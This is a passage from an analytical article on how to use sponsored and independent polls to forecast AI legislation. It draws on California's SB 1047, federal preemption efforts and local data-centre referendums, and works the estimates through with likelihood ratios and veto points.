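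Stimson never compares levels of support between questions, because "there is no science of question wording" to determine what level each should draw. For each question, he calculates support as a percentage of support plus opposition, then takes the ratio of that percentage on two dates. A ratio of 1.1 means that support on that question grew by a tenth, whatever its starting point. The algorithm sets the most recent period to 100, works backwards by averaging the ratios of all questions available in neighbouring periods, repeats the process forwards from the start, and averages the two series. It also gives more weight to questions that move together with the rest.

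Two of the preemption questions show how this would work for AI. The Institute for Family Studies found 18% in support and 55% opposed in June 2025, and 19% and 57% in November. These results score 24.7 and 25.0 on Stimson's scale. YouGov's own question scored 48.6 in November and 43.7 the following spring. If the spring is set to 100, November is 48.6/43.7 × 100, or 111, and June is 24.7/25.0 times that, or 110. Support for blocking state laws was therefore flat from June to November and then fell by about a tenth. The calculation doesn't require deciding whether the institute's 25 or YouGov's 49 was closer to the truth.

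The example departs slightly from Stimson's method, which requires the same question, answer options and sampling design each time. The institute changed its wording between June and November, while YouGov changed its sample. Few AI sponsors have repeated a question exactly. Because the scale is arbitrary, a forecaster can't use the method to tell whether a majority supports a bill, which is often what they most want to know. For SB 1047, the only evidence it would leave is a 1-point rise in net support between AIPI's first two polls, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

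*Estimating the Political Center* (McGann 2014) proposes an alternative based on item response theory, a statistical approach used for school tests. Test designers treat a question as harder when fewer pupils get it right. Stimson explains that the same logic would treat a policy question with less support as "more difficult" to agree with. On that view, the Chamber and AIPI measured the same opinion with questions of different difficulty.

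Stimson's own method doesn't assume this and allows for two questions measuring different things. That seems wiser for SB 1047, because a respondent who opposes fining small startups tens of millions of dollars may have no view on safety tests for the largest AI models.

### Reading a sponsor's worst number as a bound

If a sponsor's polls always lean its way, its least favourable published result sets a limit on actual support. Net support for SB 1047 should be no higher than AIPI's lowest result on its main question, +39, and no lower than the Chamber's −18. Setting these limits requires knowing only which way each sponsor's polls lean, not by how much.

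The resulting range is 57 points wide, which is little help in a forecast, but one end of it can still be useful. Even the Chamber's one-sided question produced only 46% opposition, so it is hard to believe that a majority of Californians would have opposed the bill after a fair description.

The assumption about direction can also be wrong. The universities' poll, at +42, is 3 points above the supposed upper bound, a gap that sampling error could explain. The problem is more serious on general questions. In four of the seven matched pairs in the previous comparison, the pro-caution group's figure was lower than the benchmark's. A forecaster who treated those figures as upper bounds would have understated public caution about AI.

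Using AIPI's lower results to tighten the bound makes matters worse. AIPI also published +32 from its question about legislators, and +15 from the last question of the joint poll. Taking the lowest of many published numbers tends to pick out results that are low by chance or that answer a different question. Bounds are best kept for questions worded so one-sidedly that the direction of the bias is obvious.

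### Averages of AI polls that already exist

The closest thing to a published average is Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a website that sorts 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries into 37 groups by meaning and gives one "agreement" figure for each group. The figure is 75.8% for mandatory safety testing of AI, based on four questions, and 59% for a six-month pause in AI development, based on six.

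The site shows no correction for who paid for a survey, and many groups mix countries. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. The group "General AI Regulation Support" shows 62.9% support, based on four questions, while "Support For General AI Regulation" shows 73%, based on three. A forecaster looking for the public's view on regulating AI could find either number.

Other efforts do not produce an average. The AI SHARE database, which Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* also describes, only collects questions. Stanford's Public Pulse publishes syntheses of issue polls by topic, with documented methods, and updates them when good new data appear. In the newsletter that reported the TrumpRx experiment, FiftyPlusOne discussed the AI polls one by one, although it gave running averages for the Texas Senate primaries, Trump's approval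 and the generic ballot. It also noted that support for a data centre fell as the location given in the questions changed from the respondent's "area" to their "community" to within 10 miles of home, which is a good reason not to average those questions.

In a 2023 review, the research group AI Impacts listed AI polls without adjusting them, and warned that AIPI is a pro-caution advocacy organisation and that three other sponsors may have agendas too. The warning was fair, but AI Impacts didn't explain how readers should use the numbers. In AIPI's poll, 49% favoured a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, while at least 58% supported a six-month pause that sounded voluntary in YouGov's own questions that spring. Lowering AIPI's figure to correct for its sponsor would have moved it further from YouGov's.

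## From public support to the chance that a law passes

The worked example put net support for SB 1047 at about +31. Even a forecaster who knew that figure exactly in August 2024 could have wrongly predicted that the bill would become law, because the public had no vote on it and the governor vetoed it.

### What happened to SB 1047

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate followed by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September without mentioning the polls. Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his main objection, that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed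 them.

A two-thirds vote in both houses can override a veto. The Senate's 30 votes were more than the 27 needed. The Assembly's 48 were six short of the 54 needed, though 16 members hadn't voted. CalMatters (2024) notes that overrides rarely happen.

CalMatters also gives the figure a forecaster should have started from at the end of August. Newsom vetoed about 18% of the nearly 1,000 bills that reached him in the last days of that session. SB 1047 was riskier than the typical bill, and the best public sign of that was opposition from leading Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. Suppose, for illustration, that prominent members of the governor's own party publicly oppose half of the bills he vetoes and a tenth of the bills he signs. The chance of a veto then rises from 18% to

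(0.18 × 0.5) / (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.1) = 52%

A majority in the polls should have pulled that number down only slightly, since most bills that reach a governor probably have majority support.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The two bills may differ less than this suggests. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that the vetoed bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's.

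A forecaster who used the 2024 polls to predict that SB 1047 would become law was wrong, but the same polls would have supported a correct prediction that California would have some law on catastrophic AI risk by the end of 2025. Broad support is probably more useful for predicting whether some law will pass than whether a particular bill will, because legislators can bring a popular idea back each year in a form that its opponents will tolerate. Polls on the original bill are then a poor guide to what the eventual law contains.

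### What happened to preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year block on state AI laws. Most voters in Common Sense Media's poll that month opposed the block. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Public opinion had no time to change much between the two votes, so it can't explain both.

But the Republican coalition had split. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress against the block. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter version with the block's main backer, Ted Cruz, but she abandoned the deal and led the effort to remove the block. Once the block was certain to lose, Cruz voted to remove it too, so the 99 votes greatly overstate how many senators disliked the idea.

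Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were seeking support for new preemption language in the defence bill. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the final text in December. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order didn't repeal any state law, and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to do so. The administration has to win in court or persuade states to back down.

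| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 14 May | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, with suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI still undecided |
| June | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish a draft with a three-year preemption of some state laws |
| 1 July | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal rules can override state AI laws that conflict with them |
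| 9 September | California enacts two bills on independent audits of AI systems |
| 19 November | Trahan publishes a summary under which stronger state laws would survive |

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws, and the laws in California and New York stand. Colorado is the state where pressure seems to have worked. EPIC complained that the new version of Colorado's law removed many safety and testing requirements, while national polls at the time showed large majorities for more regulation.

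The leading federal bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Its text would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November summary instead describes a federal floor, which would override only weaker state laws. That makes Demand Progress's question on floors and ceilings the closest poll question to the bill as Trahan now describes it.

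Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the president, who wants light regulation, can veto any AI bill. A federal floor is therefore more likely to pass the House than to be signed, and the reverse is true of a ceiling. This conflict between the House and the president matters more to the forecast than the public's preference for a floor. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September, and most of them will probably never leave committee, however much support they have.

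Bills can stop even earlier. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the bill in 2026, after the White House had called it unfixable. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia thinks public support for mandatory audits is strong and plans to bring the legislation back. His obstacle was opposition from his own party's president, which a statewide poll would not have measured.

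### Research on opinion and policy

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated each American state's support for 39 policies in eight areas, such as health care and law enforcement, and compared it with the state's laws. The laws matched majority opinion only about half the time.

They also found that a state is much more likely to have a policy when more of its people favour it. Both results can hold if legislators act only when support is well over 50%. Laws matched opinion more often on issues that attracted more public attention. For AI, this suggests that a forecaster should care less about whether support exceeds half, which it nearly always does, and more about whether the public is following the issue.

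*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) examined 1,779 national survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether each change happened within four years. Changes favoured by a narrow majority happened about 30% of the time, and those favoured by 80% happened about 43% of the time. The paper also estimated the separate influence of three groups on a common scale. The estimate was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for organised interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

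Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) dispute the conclusion that ordinary citizens have no influence. They reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where their majorities disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. When two groups agree this often, it is hard to separate their influence statistically. The 30% and 43% figures don't depend on that separation, so they are safer to use.

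An increase in support from a bare majority to 80% added 13 points to the chance of a change, or roughly half a point for each point of support. Correcting a sponsored poll by 10 points of net support, which is about 5 points of support, would therefore move the forecast by 2 or 3 points. The effect on a single AI bill is probably smaller, because Gilens and Page counted any version of the change that passed within four years.

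Paul Burstein is more optimistic in his review *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). He coded the results of 30 published studies and found that opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the time, and more when the issue was salient, meaning the public cared about it and followed it. The effect remained after researchers allowed for interest groups and parties. But researchers tend to study prominent issues because those have the most polls, so Burstein's figure is probably too high for obscure ones such as AI audit standards, which few voters follow as closely as abortion or taxes.

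### What happens when voters decide

Support for a policy can fall far between a poll and a referendum, as it did for background checks on gun buyers. In 2015 Pew found that 85% of Americans favoured background checks for private and gun-show sales. In November 2016 Maine's voters rejected such a law, with 48% in favour, and Nevada's passed one with just over 50%. Supporters had outspent opponents in both states. Washington State had passed a similar measure two years earlier with 59%.

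Part of the gap arose because Pew polled the whole country, and gun ownership is common in Maine and Nevada. But the gap is over 30 points, and differences between states probably don't explain most of it. Pew asked about a principle, while the voters had a legal text and had heard a campaign against it. Opponents could object to details, such as whether lending a gun to a friend would need a check. Requirements for AI safety tests also have very high support in principle and organised opponents who know the text. The joint poll on SB 1047 had already shown support falling in this way within a single interview.

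There has been no comparable statewide vote on an AI safety law, but in 2026 many towns voted on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Ballotpedia (2026) reported that voters had favoured tighter limits in all four measures decided by 11 August. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 more on 3 November. The side that wanted restrictions won all of them except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, and took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counts fewer measures and gives the share as 77%, which is Lundry's figure for the median measure.

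Here the polls had understated the result. Quinnipiac found 65% against a data centre in their community in March, and Annenberg found 61% in the summer. The polls were low partly because opinion was moving quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that a poll by the climate news site Heatmap found the public evenly split in September 2025. In Politico's national poll, opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

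The towns that voted were also unusual. Residents had started more than half of the measures themselves, mostly where opposition was already strong, so the 73% doesn't show how the whole country would have voted. The same problem makes two similar results from Wisconsin hard to compare. WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reports an August poll by Marquette University Law School in which 67% of the state's registered voters supported a ban of at least a year and 33% opposed it. In November 62.8% of voters in the city of Janesville approved a measure on the site of a failed data-centre project. But the measure requires a public vote on any plan worth over $450 million for the site, a former car factory (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*), so a resident could easily support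 it and oppose the statewide ban, or the reverse.

Business groups campaigned against the Janesville measure and lost. They had also sued to stop an earlier measure in Port Washington, which about two-thirds of voters approved in April. Organised spending seems less effective against a popular position when voters decide directly than when a committee does, but campaigns can still change results, as in Maine.

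Lundry's breakdown shows that the type of measure made a large difference.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on one project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that never mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

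The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on tax breaks and passed with 87%. Harwood's was one of the five votes on procedure, and the other four averaged 57%. These places differed in their voters as well as in the wording of their measures, so the table can't isolate the effect of wording. Still, most AI bills are about procedure, requiring plans, audits and reports. Polls that ask whether companies should be free to build dangerous AI may overstate how such a bill would do on a ballot.

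### How far a favourable poll should move a forecast

The standard way to update a forecast is with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (share of passing bills with this evidence / share of failing bills with this evidence)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence is almost as common among bills that fail as among bills that pass, so it should hardly change the forecast.

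Suppose that 95% of AI bills that pass have majority support in a poll, as do 85% of those that fail. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has polled on every bill. The second figure is high because most bills fail for reasons other than unpopularity, such as a committee chair who never schedules a vote. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12.

A reasonable starting chance for a state AI bill is 10%. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025, and legislators had introduced over 1,000. Of 1,000 such bills, 100 pass, 95 of them with majority public support, and 900 fail, 765 of them with majority support. A bill with majority support therefore has a 95/860, or 11%, chance of passing. For a bill in Congress, where 2% is a more realistic starting chance, a poll showing majority support raises the chance to 2.2%.

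An unfavourable poll is much more informative than a favourable one. On the same assumptions, only 5% of bills that pass and 15% of bills that fail lack majority support. That is a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers a 10% chance of passage to under 4%. Because sponsors release polls selectively, unfavourable results nearly always have to come from a benchmark pollster or the other side.

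A favourable poll from a group campaigning for a bill is even weaker evidence that the bill will pass than one from a benchmark pollster, because a sponsor that chooses the wording can nearly always get a majority. The table compares it with other evidence, again using illustrative figures.

| Evidence | Passing bills that have it | Failing bills that have it | Ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
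| Majority in a benchmark poll | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Majority in a poll by the bill's campaigners | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 10% |
| Strong supporters outnumber strong opponents | 60% | 35% | 1.7 | 16% |
| Voters name the issue among their main concerns | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Some of an opposing sponsor's usual allies back the bill | 40% | 8% | 5 | 36% |

Salience gets a fairly high ratio because legislators have more to fear from voters who will remember the vote, but it is hard to measure. Lundry describes an experiment in a survey that the firm TrueDot.ai ran for OpenAI in late October 2026. TrueDot.ai asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up only to those who said yes. In that half,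 the figure was 33%.

Other measures vary even more. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, while in the OpenAI survey, 3% named data centres as the most important issue, ranking it 14th of 15. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the gap is mainly due to the different questions, since an issue can matter to most voters and be the top issue for very few. Questions about the most important issue are more useful for forecasting legislation, because a legislator who defies the public on a minor issue is unlikely to lose a seat over it.

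Intensity, unlike salience, is how strongly each side feels. If 70% of voters mildly favour a rule and 15% would vote on that issue alone to stop it, the 15% may well win. Sponsors usually add "strongly" and "somewhat" support together in their headlines, but toplines often list them separately, so a forecaster can check intensity without new polling.

A split among a sponsor's allies gets the highest ratio because breaking ranks hurts the people who do it and directly changes the votes. The clearest example is the removal of the state-law block in July 2025. The warning in the polling was that the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative organisation, was publishing surveys that showed opposition to a provision Republican leaders wanted. Its willingness to publish them was more informative than the size of the majority it found.

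The ratios shouldn't simply be multiplied together, because a salient issue also tends to have strong supporters and to split coalitions. Multiplying all of them would count some of the same evidence more than once and raise a 10% chance to about 75%.

The calculation changes most when the public will vote on the measure. A ballot measure might start with a 50% chance of passing, and majority support in polls predicts the outcome much better than it does for a bill in a legislature. If 95% of measures that pass had majority support beforehand and 30% of those that fail did, a poll showing a majority raises the chance to 76%. The 30% allows for cases like Maine's. A forecaster who reads that campaigners plan to take an AI bill to the ballot should give their polls far more weight, and should also read the measure's wording carefully.

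Much of the difference between bills and ballot measures comes from veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a bill. Suppose a bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, then the governor, and has a 63% chance at each of these five stages. Its overall chance is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. If public support adds 2 percentage points at every stage, the overall chance is 0.65⁵, or just under 12%. If it adds 10 points only at the two floor votes, where members are most exposed to voters, the overall chance is about 13%. If the governor has decided on a veto, the chance is roughly zero in all three cases.

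Veto points also protect the status quo, whichever side that favours. They stopped both SB 1047, which was popular, and preemption, which was unpopular. Crediting the polls against preemption for its failure would be a mistake, because such a provision would probably have failed anyway.

### What the release of a poll reveals

The fact that a group published a poll can be more informative than the poll's numbers, because groups spend money on polls when they think a decision is close and they can affect it. Suppose that 40% of AI bills that pass attract a published advocacy poll, and 10% of those that fail do. Learning that a poll exists would then raise a bill's estimated chance of passing from 10% to 31%, about 20 points more than the poll's result would add. This increase applies only if the forecaster didn't already know that the bill was moving, for example from seeing it pass one chamber,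 which is better evidence of the same thing.

A poll from the losing side can be a sign that its campaign is gaining momentum. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted its numbers just before the final votes on SB 1047, when the bill was likely to pass and opponents would next have to persuade the governor to veto it. The poll was therefore weak evidence about voters' views but fair evidence that a serious veto campaign had begun.

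A sponsor's choice of whom to poll shows which lawmakers' votes it thinks it can still influence. For example, Demand Progress asked Democrats about their own leaders, and the Tech Oversight Project polled Obernolte's and Trahan's districts.

The arguments in the questionnaire show what the sponsor expects to work. TechNet asked about China and about 50 conflicting state rules, and made little effort to persuade people that AI is safe. Anyone who read those questions could have predicted the case that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made a year later. At a public debate a month after the midterms, he said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and asked for a harmonised national approach, according to Keith.

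Poll questions can also show which concessions a side is considering. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported less than three weeks before the midterms that support for statewide moratoriums softened if AI companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. A question like that is most useful to someone deciding what to offer, so legislation with those conditions is more likely than the raw support for a moratorium would suggest.

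These inferences are weaker when a sponsor polls at nearly regular intervals, as the AI Policy Institute does. Its next release is weak evidence of whether a bill is close, compared with a group's first published poll on AI.

### Forecasts and markets on AI bills

If traders read polls well, the price of a contract on an AI bill would be a useful check on a forecast based on polls. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, traded on whether SB 1047 would become law. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether prices on AI bills move when a poll comes out.

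If the reasoning above is right, a test would find almost no effect. A sensible trader should move a 10% price to 11% at most after a favourable poll, and the price of a thinly traded contract can easily change by 3 points in a day for no clear reason. With that much noise, the average change over n polls has a standard error of 3/√n points. A 1-point effect would therefore need about 36 polls to reach two standard errors, and SB 1047 had only nine.

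Large movements after an advocacy poll would be easier to detect and more likely to be mistakes, as with the leaked polls in the Hawaii primary.

Once an AI bill has passed the legislature, a forecaster learns more from the governor's speeches, past vetoes and allies than from another look at the headline poll results. Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source AI. Correcting the polls for sponsor lean that week would have given an excellent estimate of public opinion but a poor forecast of whether the bill would become law.
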